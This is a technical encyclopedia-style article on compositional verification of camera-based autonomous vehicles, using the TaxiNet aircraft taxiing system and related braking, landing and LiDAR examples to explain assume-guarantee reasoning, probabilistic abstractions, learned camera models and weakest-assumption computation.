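# Compositional verification of closed-loop systems with neural network perception

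## What is being verified, and why split the system in two?

Compositional verification of closed-loop systems with neural network perception is a group of methods for proving the safety of vehicles that steer by camera, such as aircraft on a taxiway, cars keeping their lane or drones coming in to land. A neural network estimates the vehicle's position from camera images, and a conventional control program steers using that estimate. Verifying such a system means using a mathematical model of it to prove that it never enters a state its designers have declared dangerous, or to compute how likely it is to enter one. The methods are compositional because they analyze the parts separately and then combine the results.

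Engineers already test these vehicles in simulators and in the field. These tests work on full-scale systems, but they guarantee nothing about untested runs, as Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. A proof provides that guarantee, within the limits of its model.

### The loop and its notation

The system has four parts. A sensor, usually a camera, records an image. A perception network computes an estimate of the vehicle's state from the image, and a controller chooses a command from the estimate. The dynamics, meaning the physical response of the vehicle, then carry it to a new state, where the camera records the next image. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write one turn of this loop, at time step t, as four equations:

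- sensor: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- perception network: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- controller: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

The true state of the vehicle, also called the actual, is s; ŝ is the estimate, o is the image and u is the command. The letter e stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light and weather, and Peper and colleagues treat it as a random draw from an unknown distribution. Because e varies, one position of the vehicle can produce many images, and the same network can return different estimates for it. The sensor and the network together form the perception module, which takes the actual and returns the estimate. Other papers write c for the camera, p for the network and s_est for the estimate.

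The loop is closed because the command changes the state that the camera records next. A program that sorts photographs has no such loop, because mislabeling one picture does not change the next.

Safety is a condition on the actual state s, but the controller receives only the estimate ŝ. Engineers wrote the controller and have usable equations for the vehicle's dynamics. Nobody has a comparable description of every image a camera might record, such as on a wet taxiway at dusk, or of what a network with millions of parameters computes from it. Compositional verification therefore splits the system into two subsystems, M1, which contains the controller and the dynamics, and M2, which contains the sensor and the perception network. They exchange only actuals and estimates, each of which is a pair of numbers in the taxiing example below.

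The equations simplify perception by making each estimate depend on a single image, whereas many real perception systems combine several images over time. Mitra and colleagues list modelling such systems as future work.

### TaxiNet, the running example

An experimental Boeing system for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway recurs as an example throughout this literature. Its perception network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and returns two numbers. The cross-track error (cte) is the distance in metres from the aircraft to the centre line, and the heading error (he) is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's heading and that line. The network has 24 layers, including five convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in the image, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons before the output. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based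 Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a version with a forward-facing camera on the right wing and a controller of handwritten code that outputs a steering angle.

Two studies from 2023 supply most of the worked numbers. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, compute how likely the aircraft is to fail. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, look for guarantees that hold in the worst case, with no probabilities in them. Both take the same two requirements from their industrial partner:

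- the aircraft never leaves the taxiway: |cte| ≤ 8 metres;
- the aircraft never turns too far from the line: |he| ≤ 35 degrees, since beyond that angle it becomes difficult to manoeuvre.

Limits vary between studies. In the 2020 study, Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, so "TaxiNet is safe" can mean different things in different papers. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses the same taxiing task but a different network architecture and image size.

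On 11,108 images from the industrial partner, the 24-layer network had a mean absolute error of 1.185 metres in cte and 7.86 degrees in he. The two 2023 studies divide the network's real-valued outputs and the actual state into classes, because their controller model chooses among a few commands based on coarse position classes. The probabilistic model has five classes for cte and three for he, which gives 15 states, plus a label for error. The simplest form of the worst-case model has three classes for each.

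| Class in words | Worst-case model | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|
| far left of centre | (none) | cte = 3: −8 to −4.8 m |
| left of centre | cte = 0: −8 to −2.7 m | cte = 1: −4.8 to −1.6 m |
| centre | cte = 1: −2.7 to 2.7 m | cte = 0: −1.6 to 1.6 m |
| right of centre | cte = 2: 2.7 to 8 m | cte = 2: 1.6 to 4.8 m |
| far right of centre | (none) | cte = 4: 4.8 to 8 m |
| heading left | he = 1: −35° to about −11.67° | he = 1: the same |
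| heading straight | he = 0: about −11.67° to 11.66° | he = 0: the same |
| heading right | he = 2: about 11.66° to 35° | he = 2: the same |

The two papers number the aircraft's position classes differently. In the worst-case model, 0, 1 and 2 run from left to right, so the aircraft starts in state (1, 0). In the probabilistic model, 0 is the centre, so the same starting state is (0, 0), which in the worst-case model means an aircraft to the left of the line. The heading classes agree. Naming the classes in words avoids confusion. The worst-case study's published controller code also has a mistake in its first line, which gives cte = 0 where the accompanying text requires cte = 1, the centre.

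A cte class in the probabilistic model is 3.2 metres wide, so an average error of 1.185 metres is often enough to push an estimate into the neighbouring class. The system normalises the network's outputs to lie within the safe range, so the estimate never falls in the error class and places the aircraft on the taxiway even when it has left.

### Why high test accuracy does not settle safety

The usual measure of a perception network is its accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. But a misread image affects the vehicle only through the resulting command. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a traffic light. A car that mistakes green for yellow may do no harm, but its designers would want a guarantee that it never mistakes red for green.

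The taxiing controller shows this more clearly. In the worst-case model, it has three commands (go straight, turn left, turn right) and nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, the correct estimate makes the controller go straight. The estimate "left of centre, heading right" gets both numbers wrong but leads to the same command, because an aircraft in that position would already be returning to the line. The estimate "left of centre, heading straight" gets only one number wrong, but it makes the controller turn right. A score that counts correct outputs would rank this estimate above the previous one, even though only this one leads to a wrong command.

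After that mistaken right turn, the aircraft in the model is right of centre and heading right, and only a left turn will keep it on the taxiway. Three of the nine estimates produce a left turn. If the network instead outputs "centre, heading straight", which would have been correct one step earlier, the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. A correct estimate at this second step would have brought the aircraft back despite the first mistake.

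Mistakes also cluster in certain states. In the data behind the worst-case study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the network is correct in 96.2 per cent of cases when the aircraft is at the centre, but when the aircraft is left of centre, the network reports "centre" in 68.1 per cent of cases. The probabilistic study attributes the good performance on the line to training, which used mainly scenarios where the aircraft follows it. Overall accuracy weights each position by how often it occurs in the test set. The loop visits positions in different proportions, and one bad command can take the aircraft to the positions where the network is least accurate.

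All of this holds even when the images in operation resemble the test images. Vision networks are known to be fragile when the images differ, so the measured accuracy may then no longer apply.

### Model checking and the error state

Model checking is an automatic method for answering such questions about a finite model, which consists of states and the permitted moves between them. A model checker explores every state that any sequence of moves can reach, whereas a simulation follows one sequence at a time.

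A safety property requires that something bad never happens. To check it, the modeller adds an error state and sends every move that violates the property there. The property holds if no path leads from the starting state to the error state. If such a path exists, the tool can return it as a counterexample, like the two-step departure from the taxiway above. In the worst-case taxiing model, the dynamics move to the error state when the aircraft leaves the taxiway or exceeds the permitted angle.

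With three cte classes, the controller and dynamics together have 99 states and 155 transitions, which a tool explores in a fraction of a second. There are too many possible images to explore this way. An image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 colour values, and if each takes one of 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 520,000 digits. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu made the same point in 2018 with a larger image. There is also no formal definition of which images show a taxiway from three metres left of the line.

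Closed-loop proofs exist for neural network controllers that take a few numbers as input. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes such networks as relatively straightforward to verify because they generally consist of several fully connected layers. Researchers are also working on proofs that include the perception step. For example, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the real perception with a learned surrogate.

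Model checking proves properties of the discrete model, and the proof carries over to the real vehicle only as far as the model covers what that vehicle can do. In the taxiing model, for example, the aircraft moves by at most one cte class per step, but a real aircraft is not guaranteed to stay within that limit.

### Discrete-time Markov chains

A path to the error state may exist and still be very unlikely. To find out how unlikely, the modeller attaches a probability to each move. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a model that moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker then computes the chance of reaching the error state. In the notation of the tools the first taxiing requirement becomes

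P=? [ F (|cte| > 8 m) ],

where F stands for "eventually" and P=? asks for the probability.

The probability that a run fails differs from the error rate per step. Suppose a chain has one safe state and one error state, and each step moves it from safe to error with probability 0.01. The chance of still being safe after 30 steps is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so the chance of failure is about 26 per cent. A real loop has more states and ways to recover, so calculating the risk requires a tool, but the risk still depends on the length of the run and the states it passes through.

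It is a strong assumption that probabilities depend only on the current state. In the taxiing model, it means that for a given position, a misread image is no more likely just after another misread image than at any other time. A minute of low sun would violate this assumption unless the modeller included lighting in the state.

### The assume-guarantee rule

M1 cannot be proved safe by itself. If the estimates may take any value at any time, the aircraft can leave the taxiway, as the two-step example showed, so the proof needs a condition on the estimates. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this condition explicit. One proves a property of a component under an assumption about the rest of the system, then shows that the rest meets the assumption.

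The notation is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which is true if every system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The simplest rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩: the controller and dynamics satisfy P under A;
- ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩: the perception module satisfies A, with no assumption of its own;
- therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩: the two together satisfy P.

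The sign ∥ means that the components run in parallel and synchronise on the actions they share, here the actuals and the estimates. The first premise does not involve images, so it can be checked with an ordinary model checker. The second premise contains all the difficulties that come from cameras and networks.

How hard each premise is to prove depends on the choice of A. If A requires the estimate to always be the correct class, the first premise holds for the taxiing system, as Păsăreanu and colleagues showed by checking their model with perfect perception and finding no path to the error state. But the second premise is false, because the real network makes mistakes. If A permits every estimate, the second premise is trivially true and the first fails. A useful assumption lies between these extremes, loose enough for a real network to meet and strict enough to keep the aircraft on the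 taxiway. The most permissive assumption that still guarantees P is called the weakest assumption, and an algorithm can construct it for finite models.

If the second premise fails for a particular A, the system may still be safe, because A may be stronger than safety requires. But if A is the weakest assumption, a perception module that violates it makes the system unsafe.

### From Jones and Pnueli to deep learning components

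Assume-guarantee reasoning is much older than deep learning. In the slides for *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu traces it to work by Jones in 1983 and Pnueli in 1985. It was developed because engineers design a component to meet its requirements in particular surroundings, so anyone verifying the component has to specify those surroundings. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the assumption/guarantee style as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow.

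In 2018 Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed applying compositional verification to autonomous systems with deep learning components. Their example was an emergency braking system that must stop a car within three seconds when the traffic light is red. They split this property in two. The braking system and the vehicle had to guarantee a stop within three seconds whenever the network's output was "red". The network had to guarantee the right output, at least for some images. To find those images, they proposed grouping training inputs that lie close together and share a label, drawing a region around each group, and using a verification tool to prove that the network gives every input in the region the same label.

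They applied this second step to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these the network could not give any wrong label, and in the other 52 it could not give certain specified wrong labels. But an ACAS Xu network has only five numerical inputs, far fewer than a camera image would supply. The guarantees also do not cover a red light whose image lies outside every proved region. The authors suggested run-time guards that would detect such inputs and trigger a fail-safe action. More generally, Mitra and colleagues note that the resulting contract holds for the network but may not be sufficient to prove the system safe.

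The 2023 worst-case study, whose authors include all three from the 2018 proposal, reversed the procedure. It starts with the controller and the dynamics, leaves out the network, and derives the conditions that the network's outputs would have to satisfy.

### What to put in place of perception

Once the loop is cut, analysing M1 requires a substitute for the perception module, and the main lines of work differ in which substitute they use.

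One substitute for the perception component is a requirement on its estimates. The analysis starts from worst-case perception, in which any estimate may follow any actual value, and computes which estimates must not occur if the vehicle is to stay safe. It needs no images, and its guarantee contains no probabilities. However, it does not show whether an existing network meets the requirement, which nobody can prove directly for a large network.

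An error bound starts from the network's observed behaviour instead. In the simplest case, the estimate lies within a fixed distance of the true value, and the analysis shows that the controller tolerates any error up to that size. A single bound for all states is often too crude, so perception contracts let the set of allowed estimates vary with the state. This set must be large enough to contain the real module's estimates and small enough to keep the loop safe. The guarantee is again not probabilistic as long as the module stays within the contract, but the evidence that it does comes from data.

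The modeller can measure probabilities by counting how often the network reports each class in each actual state, then place the resulting table, called a probabilistic abstraction, in the loop. This method allows for dangerous errors by the network and gives a probability of failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues call it an average-case analysis. It assumes that the test images are independent samples from the conditions the vehicle will meet.

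## Why not model the camera and analyse the network directly?

These substitutes for the perception module all avoid analysing the network itself. A more direct method is to model the camera mathematically, join that model to the network, and verify the two as a single function of the vehicle's true state.

In the notation introduced earlier, the modeller replaces the unknown sensor g with a model ĝ. This model takes the state s and a few extra numbers z, called latent variables, which stand for light, ground markings and anything else that alters the image. The estimate is then

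ŝ = h(ĝ(s, z)), with z anywhere in a fixed set Z,

where h is the actual network. A claim such as "from this position, the estimate is never more than a metre off" now has an exact meaning, since it must hold for every z in Z. It has no such meaning for a real camera, whose possible images no established method can describe, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out.

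Joining the camera model to the network also reduces the input from hundreds or thousands of pixels to a handful of numbers, so engineers can divide the range of each state variable into small cells. For each cell, they run a network verifier, a program that takes a range for every input of a neural network and computes a range that is certain to contain every output.

### A learned camera for the taxiing aircraft

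Katz, Corso and colleagues applied this method to the taxiing problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). Their camera model came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator that produces images against a discriminator that learns to tell them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, along with two latent variables, as input.

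The training images were 10,000 flight-simulator pictures covering 200 metres of one runway. Katz and colleagues reduced them to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, the input size of the controller they were checking. That controller is therefore much smaller than the 24-layer TaxiNet. It estimates cte and he, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74 × cte − 0.44 × he. The team trained a convolutional generator, then trained a simpler network to copy it because most verifiers at the time accepted only fully connected layers with simple activation functions.

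The verification has four steps:

1. Divide positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can produce, over all states in the cell and all permitted values of z.
3. Use the aircraft's equations of motion to turn these limits into a rectangle of possible next states, and count every cell that overlaps it as reachable.
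4. Mark the cells beyond the runway edge as unsafe, then mark every cell from which a marked cell is reachable, and repeat until nothing changes. The unmarked cells are safe.

The analysis guaranteed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. In the unproved cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no room to turn. A second calculation followed the set of reachable states forward in time from any start within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line. Within 16 seconds, the set shrinks to a small region around the line and stays there.

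### Why a safe system can fail the analysis

The computed set of reachable states is always at least as large as the true one, and if it is much larger, the proof fails even for a safe vehicle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) traced the excess to two causes.

One problem is that the method bounds the command and the state separately, which loses the connection between them. Suppose the position x lies between 0 and 1 and the command u is always −x, so that the next position x + u is exactly 0. An analysis that uses only the separate ranges, 0 to 1 for x and −1 to 0 for u, puts the next position anywhere from −1 to 1. To keep the connection, Cai and colleagues included the equations of motion in the function they verify, a step they call composition.

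The other cause is rounding up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues rounded less often by unrolling the loop, which means joining two or three steps into one larger network and rounding only at the end. On the taxiing problem, composition and two-step unrolling cut the final set of reachable cells from 661 to 240.

Rounding weakened the results more in their other example, an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance, up to 60 metres, and the speed, up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells. Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, even for a car almost at rest 60 metres away. A car in the slowest cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds, but each cell is 60 centimetres long. From some starting points the car crosses into the next cell, so the analysis counts all of that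 cell as reachable, and the next step can start from its far side. After about a hundred steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle.

Unrolling two turns proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. The car crashed in simulations from 3,463 other cells, which left 38.7 per cent undecided. When Cai and colleagues halved the command rate to 10 per second, the undecided share fell to 7.4 per cent, although the car braked slightly worse. Most of the undecided cells had therefore been undecided because of the analysis, not because they were dangerous.

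### Cameras built from geometry

For a simple scene, one can derive the camera model from optics instead of training one. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft approaching a runway. It models the runway as two straight lines and the camera's output as a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, where a pixel is 1 if a line passes through it.

A pinhole camera model divides by distance, and the chosen type of network, built from ReLU units that replace negative numbers with zero, cannot reproduce division exactly. The aircraft's state was therefore described by where the ends of the runway lines fall in the image, plus one number computed from those coordinates. Testing whether a line crosses the edge of a pixel then takes only sums, multiplication by constants and comparisons of signs, all of which a ReLU network with hand-set weights can do without error.

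Santa Cruz and Shoukry then calculated, for each region of states, how far the command could differ from the command at the region's centre without breaking the safety requirement. A network verifier checked whether the joined network stayed within that margin. They report that the controller passed, but the requirement was only that the aircraft avoid one unsafe configuration over 20 steps. The model has no image noise, and the aircraft flies at constant speed, already lined up with the runway.

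*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, presents AirVerif, a tool that runs the network instead of analysing it. Because an image consists of discrete pixels, a camera that moves slightly can record the same image. AirVerif works in a computer-graphics scene made of triangles. It splits the starting region into pieces within which the camera records the same image, runs the network once for each piece, and moves the piece according to the resulting command. When the tool reaches an answer, the answer is exact, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the detail of the scene. On a scene with 786 edges, the tool could prove safety only from a smaller starting region.

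A follow-up tool, CamVerif, replaces these pieces with interval images, which give each pixel a range of colours wide enough to cover every image visible from a region. A network verifier then computes which commands are possible. If a collision appears, the tool splits the region to check whether it is real. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues used it on scenes with up to 95,850 edges, including London streets from OpenStreetMap. It proved a drone's flight safe there over 10.5 metres. In smaller scenes, five runs with the target 25.5 metres away were still undecided after 20 hours.

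### How large a network can be analysed

The networks in these studies are small, and the computing times are already long.

| Study | Image | Network | Starting states | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, taxiing | 8 × 16, grey | 8 dense layers, including the generator | 16,384 cells | not reported |
| Cai and colleagues, taxiing | 8 × 16, grey | the same | 16,384 cells | 51 hours for one turn at a time, 3,955 for two |
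| Cai and colleagues, braking | 32 × 32, grey | 8 convolutional layers, including the generator | 10,000 cells | 374 hours for three turns |
| Cai and colleagues, braking | 32 × 32, colour | 22 convolutional and 2 self-attention layers, including the generator | 10,000 cells | 3,609 hours for three turns |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry, landing | 16 × 16, black and white | 2 layers of 128 neurons, plus 17,408 camera neurons per runway line | 4,096 regions | 76 seconds per region on average |
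| Habeeb and colleagues, AirVerif | 49 × 49, colour | 5 layers, run but not analysed | a 1 cm cube | 3 to 40 minutes per scene proved safe |
| Habeeb and colleagues, CamVerif | 49 × 49, colour | 5 layers | a 1 cm cube | 3 minutes to 82 hours per scene proved safe |

The full TaxiNet's input is 30 times as large as the largest image in the table. Adding state variables also makes the analysis harder. With 128 divisions per variable, two variables give 16,384 cells and four give 268 million.

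The newest results come from better search and smaller camera models. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* describes a procedure that first looks for crashes by simulation, then tries bounds that take little compute on each remaining cell, and uses unrolling only for cells that these bounds can't settle. It also works backwards from the unsafe states. For every cell of the grey-image braking problem, including the 38 per cent that had been undecided, the procedure either proved the cell safe or found a crash from it.

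For the colour version, the same study trained a new camera model and settled over 80 per cent of the state space. It describes these as the first results for that version, although Cai and colleagues had already reported results for a colour-image controller at 10 commands per second. Across the study's taxiing and braking problems, the new models reproduce unseen simulator images more accurately than the GANs, with as little as 1/130 of the parameters. This is progress, but the benchmark still has only two state variables.

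### Images the model cannot produce

A faster verifier does not help with images outside the camera model. A similar problem arose with a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Researchers had proved four of the car's controllers safe using a geometric model of the scanner. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on a real track, the four completed 80, 90, 90 and 0 per cent of their runs safely. Shiny surfaces had deflected some of the laser beams, so the walls appeared to have gaps in them.

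Learned cameras can leave out images in less obvious ways. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on it would not have covered views with a dash. To detect such omissions, they measured recall by computing the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. The generator they chose did much better on this measure. But the training images were simulated, so recall does not measure how close the generator's images are to photographs of a runway.

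The choice of Z also matters. Katz and colleagues cut the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced faulty images near the limits, and recall hardly changed. The braking proofs by Cai and colleagues cover a much narrower range, with each latent value within ±0.01. The generator's four inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so a random draw would fall inside the verified range about four times in a billion.

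A range of GAN latents does not correspond to any known range of weather or light. The world model in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* addresses this by using physical quantities, such as lighting, as its latent variables, so that engineers can state which conditions a proof covers. The deterministic world model in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) is easier to verify, but it produces only one image for each state and so leaves out changes in the surroundings.

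Waite and colleagues tried to close the gap with real data. They kept the geometric model of the scanner and added a noise model fitted to scans from 115 real runs. For each of 21 beams, a classifier predicts from the car's position and the ideal scan whether the beam will be lost, and the model sets lost beams to the maximum distance. They chose a classifier because a network that generated scans directly would have continuous output, so it would also produce distances between the wall and the maximum, which the real scanner does not report.

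The proof used a noise model that reproduced 87 per cent of whole scans correctly. A larger model reached 100 per cent, but larger models are harder to verify. Waite and colleagues also added a small network that cleans the scans before the controller receives them. They proved that the car takes a right-hand turn safely from a narrow band of starting positions. They split this band into 8,236 intervals, which took about three hours each to verify on average.

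The researchers fitted the noise model to all 115 runs and kept none for testing, so this result is weaker than it may seem. The steering commands for the modelled and real scans differed little on average, but on some scans they differed by the full range of 30 degrees. The study's camera example used simulated images with artificial blur and contrast, so it provides no evidence that the method works for real photographs.

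### Where a sensor model is the better choice

Direct analysis suits sensors with simple physics. In a flat map with straight walls, engineers can divide the floor into regions where each LiDAR reading is a linear function of the robot's position. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) uses such a division to analyse a robot together with its neural network controller. Runway lines allow a similar approach for a camera. A fixed site also helps, because engineers can model it in detail once. For example, CamVerif's second test vehicle was a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor.

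The method is also preferable when designers need a guarantee for every image in a defined set. A test set contains only recorded images, so a table of error rates based on it leaves out whatever was not recorded. A verifier covers all combinations of position and modelled conditions, including rare ones, and does not assume that errors at successive steps are independent. In the world-model study, the latent variables may take any permitted value at every step, so the proof also covers a long run of unfavourable images. If the controller fails, the search can return the starting state and the sequence of images that led to the crash, which engineers can use to retrain the network.

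## How can a safety requirement on the vehicle become a requirement on the network?

Direct analysis needs a camera model and a network small enough for a verifier to analyze. The worst-case method that Păsăreanu and colleagues published in 2023 needs neither, so the requirement it produces applies to any camera and any network.

Pasareanu divides the analysis into an optimistic stage, which assumes perfect perception, and a pessimistic stage, in which the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong.

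### Checking the controller with perfect perception

If the aircraft can leave the taxiway even when every estimate is correct, the fault is in the controller or the dynamics, and a better network will not fix it. The optimistic stage checks for such faults and found none in the taxiing model.

This check tries only one of the controller's rules, because the published model starts with the aircraft on the centre line, heading straight, and with perfect estimates it never leaves that state. The other starting states are easy to check by hand. From each of the nine combinations of position and heading, correct estimates bring the aircraft back to the centre line in at most three steps. For example, an aircraft right of centre and heading right turns left to straighten, left again to reach the centre heading left, and then right to line up.

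### Labelled transition systems

The pessimistic stage describes each component as a labelled transition system (LTS), which consists of

- a finite set of states Q;
- an alphabet Σ, the set of actions that other components can observe;
- a set δ of transitions (q, a, q′), each leading from state q to state q′ by an action a, which is either in Σ or the internal action τ;
- an initial state q₀.

A trace is a sequence of observable actions that an LTS can perform from its initial state. Two LTSs in parallel synchronise on the actions their alphabets share and perform all others separately. In the taxiing model, the controller and the dynamics share the commands.

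Hiding an action replaces it with τ, so that other components can no longer observe it. A safety property P is also an LTS, whose traces are the permitted behaviours. Adding the error state to P gives its error automaton, P_err.

With these terms, the weakest assumption has an exact definition. Let M be a component, and let Σ now be the part of its interface that the assumption may mention. The weakest assumption A_w is an LTS over Σ such that, for every component N,

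M ∥ N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A_w,

where M's actions outside Σ are hidden. N satisfies A_w if every trace of N, reduced to the actions in Σ, is also a trace of A_w.

### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues adapted an algorithm that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer had published in 2002 for ordinary software. It has six steps:

1. Compose M1, the controller and dynamics, with P_err. Nothing restricts the estimates yet, so the result contains every way in which wrong estimates can lead to a violation.
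2. Hide all actions outside Σ. If Σ contains the actuals and the estimates, this hides the commands.
3. Propagate errors backward. If an internal action or an actual leads from some state to the error state, treat that state as an error too, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Determinise, so that each trace leads to exactly one state. Each new state is the set of old states that the trace could have reached. If the set contains the error state, the whole set counts as an error, because the trace does not guarantee safety.
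5. Complete the LTS. Wherever a state has no transition for some action, add one to a new sink state, from which every action is permitted. M1 never performs these missing actions, so they need no restriction.
6. Remove the error state and every transition into it. The remaining LTS is the weakest assumption.

For the taxiing model with three position classes, step 4 gives 14 states besides the error state. In seven of them the controller is waiting for an estimate, and in the other seven the next event is an update of the aircraft's actual position and heading. There are seven of each because the aircraft can reach only seven of the nine combinations of position and heading. For instance, it can't be left of centre and heading right, because in this model it would have to come from beyond the left edge.

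### Why errors propagate over actuals

The 2002 algorithm propagated errors only over internal actions, which can be too little for a perception module. Suppose the property forbids the actual "off the taxiway". A bad estimate leads to a bad command, and the dynamics then produce that actual. If the algorithm removed only this last transition, the resulting assumption would permit the bad estimate and require the perception module to block the actual that follows. No perception module can do that, because the aircraft leaves the taxiway whether or not the camera records it. Propagating the error back over the actual instead restricts the estimate, which the module controls.

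This step makes no difference in the taxiing model, because the dynamics enter the error state through an internal action. An earlier draft by Păsăreanu and colleagues omits the step, and its result has the same 14 states.

The study's main theorem states that the computed assumption over actuals and estimates is the weakest. For every perception module M2, the whole system M1 ∥ M2 satisfies P if and only if M2 satisfies the assumption. The assumption is therefore strict enough to guarantee P but excludes no safe module.

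To prove the "only if" part, suppose that M2 violates the assumption. Then M2 allows a sequence of actuals and estimates that ends in a forbidden estimate. By construction, this sequence takes M1 to the error state, either immediately or after one more actual. Because actuals and estimates alternate, M2 must read that actual next, so the complete system can reach the error state.

The theorem takes no account of how often a forbidden estimate occurs. A module that produces one in a billion images violates the assumption.

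### One state worked by hand

When the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, only a left turn is safe. Going straight takes it off the taxiway, as in the earlier two-step example, and turning right takes it past the permitted angle. Turning left leaves it right of centre but heading straight. The controller turns left on three estimates: "right of centre, heading right", "right of centre, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The first is correct, and each of the others has one of the two numbers in the wrong class. The remaining six estimates lead to the error state in step 3, so the assumption forbids them here.

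An aircraft left of centre and heading left must turn right, so the assumption again allows three estimates. In four other states two of the three commands are safe, so it allows six. When the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, it can recover from any single command, so the assumption allows all nine estimates. Across the seven states the assumption allows 39 of the 63 pairs of actual and estimated states, whereas perfect perception would produce only seven.

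### Local specifications

The assumption describes sequences, but engineers usually test and train a network on single images. A second algorithm therefore extracts local specifications, which are rules for single images. It searches the states found in step 4 for those from which some estimate leads to the error state. For each of these states, it collects the remaining, safe estimates. It then produces a rule for every actual value that leads into the state, requiring the network's estimate for that value to be one of the safe ones.

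Translated into metres and degrees, with an asterisk for the actual, the rule for the state above is:

if 2.7 ≤ cte* < 8 and 11.66 < he* ≤ 35, then either

- −2.7 ≤ cte ≤ 2.7 and 11.66 < he ≤ 35, or
- 2.7 ≤ cte < 8 and −11.67 ≤ he ≤ 35.

Under this rule, an estimate with larger errors can pass while one with smaller errors fails. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres right of the line and heading 20 degrees to the right. An estimate of 2 metres left and 30 degrees right is off by 7 metres and 10 degrees, but it passes because the controller still turns left. An estimate of 2.6 metres right and 11 degrees right is off by only 2.4 metres and 9 degrees, but it fails because both values fall in the middle classes, so the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

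A perception module that meets all the local specifications also satisfies the assumption. If it did not, one of its traces would end in a forbidden estimate from some state, but the local specification for that state rules out that estimate.

A network can satisfy the assumption without satisfying the local specifications, because a local specification does not depend on history. In general, the same actual can occur after different histories that allow different estimates, and the local specifications then require an estimate that is safe after all of them. This does not happen in the small taxiing model, where each actual leads to only one state, but the local specifications are still stricter than the assumption there. For example, a network that is always right on the centre line and often wrong elsewhere satisfies the assumption, because in the model the aircraft starts on the line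 and, with this network, never leaves it. The network fails the local specifications because they also cover images from positions that this aircraft would never reach.

### Assumptions over estimates alone

A vehicle in operation has no access to its actual state, so it cannot check an assumption that refers to that state. By hiding the actual values in step 2, the same algorithm can compute an assumption over the estimates alone. This assumption can serve as a run-time monitor.

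Hiding the actuals can only make the assumption stricter. Suppose the model included gusts of wind, so that after one command the aircraft could be either right of centre heading right or left of centre heading left. An assumption that includes the actuals can require a left turn in the first case and a right turn in the second. The estimates alone do not distinguish the two cases, and no estimate is safe in both. The assumption may even be empty, in which case no condition on the estimates alone can guarantee safety.

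In the published model, expressing the assumption over estimates loses no information. The aircraft starts in a known state and each command has one outcome, so the sequence of estimates determines where the aircraft is. The assumption has seven states, one for each reachable combination of position and heading.

### How the computation scales

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the computation with finer position classes, keeping the three heading classes. They ran it on a laptop, and the results are for the assumption over estimates alone.

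| Position classes | Possible estimates | Assumption states | Controller and dynamics states | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 99 | 0.08 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 13 | 261 | 0.13 | 10.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 19 | 495 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
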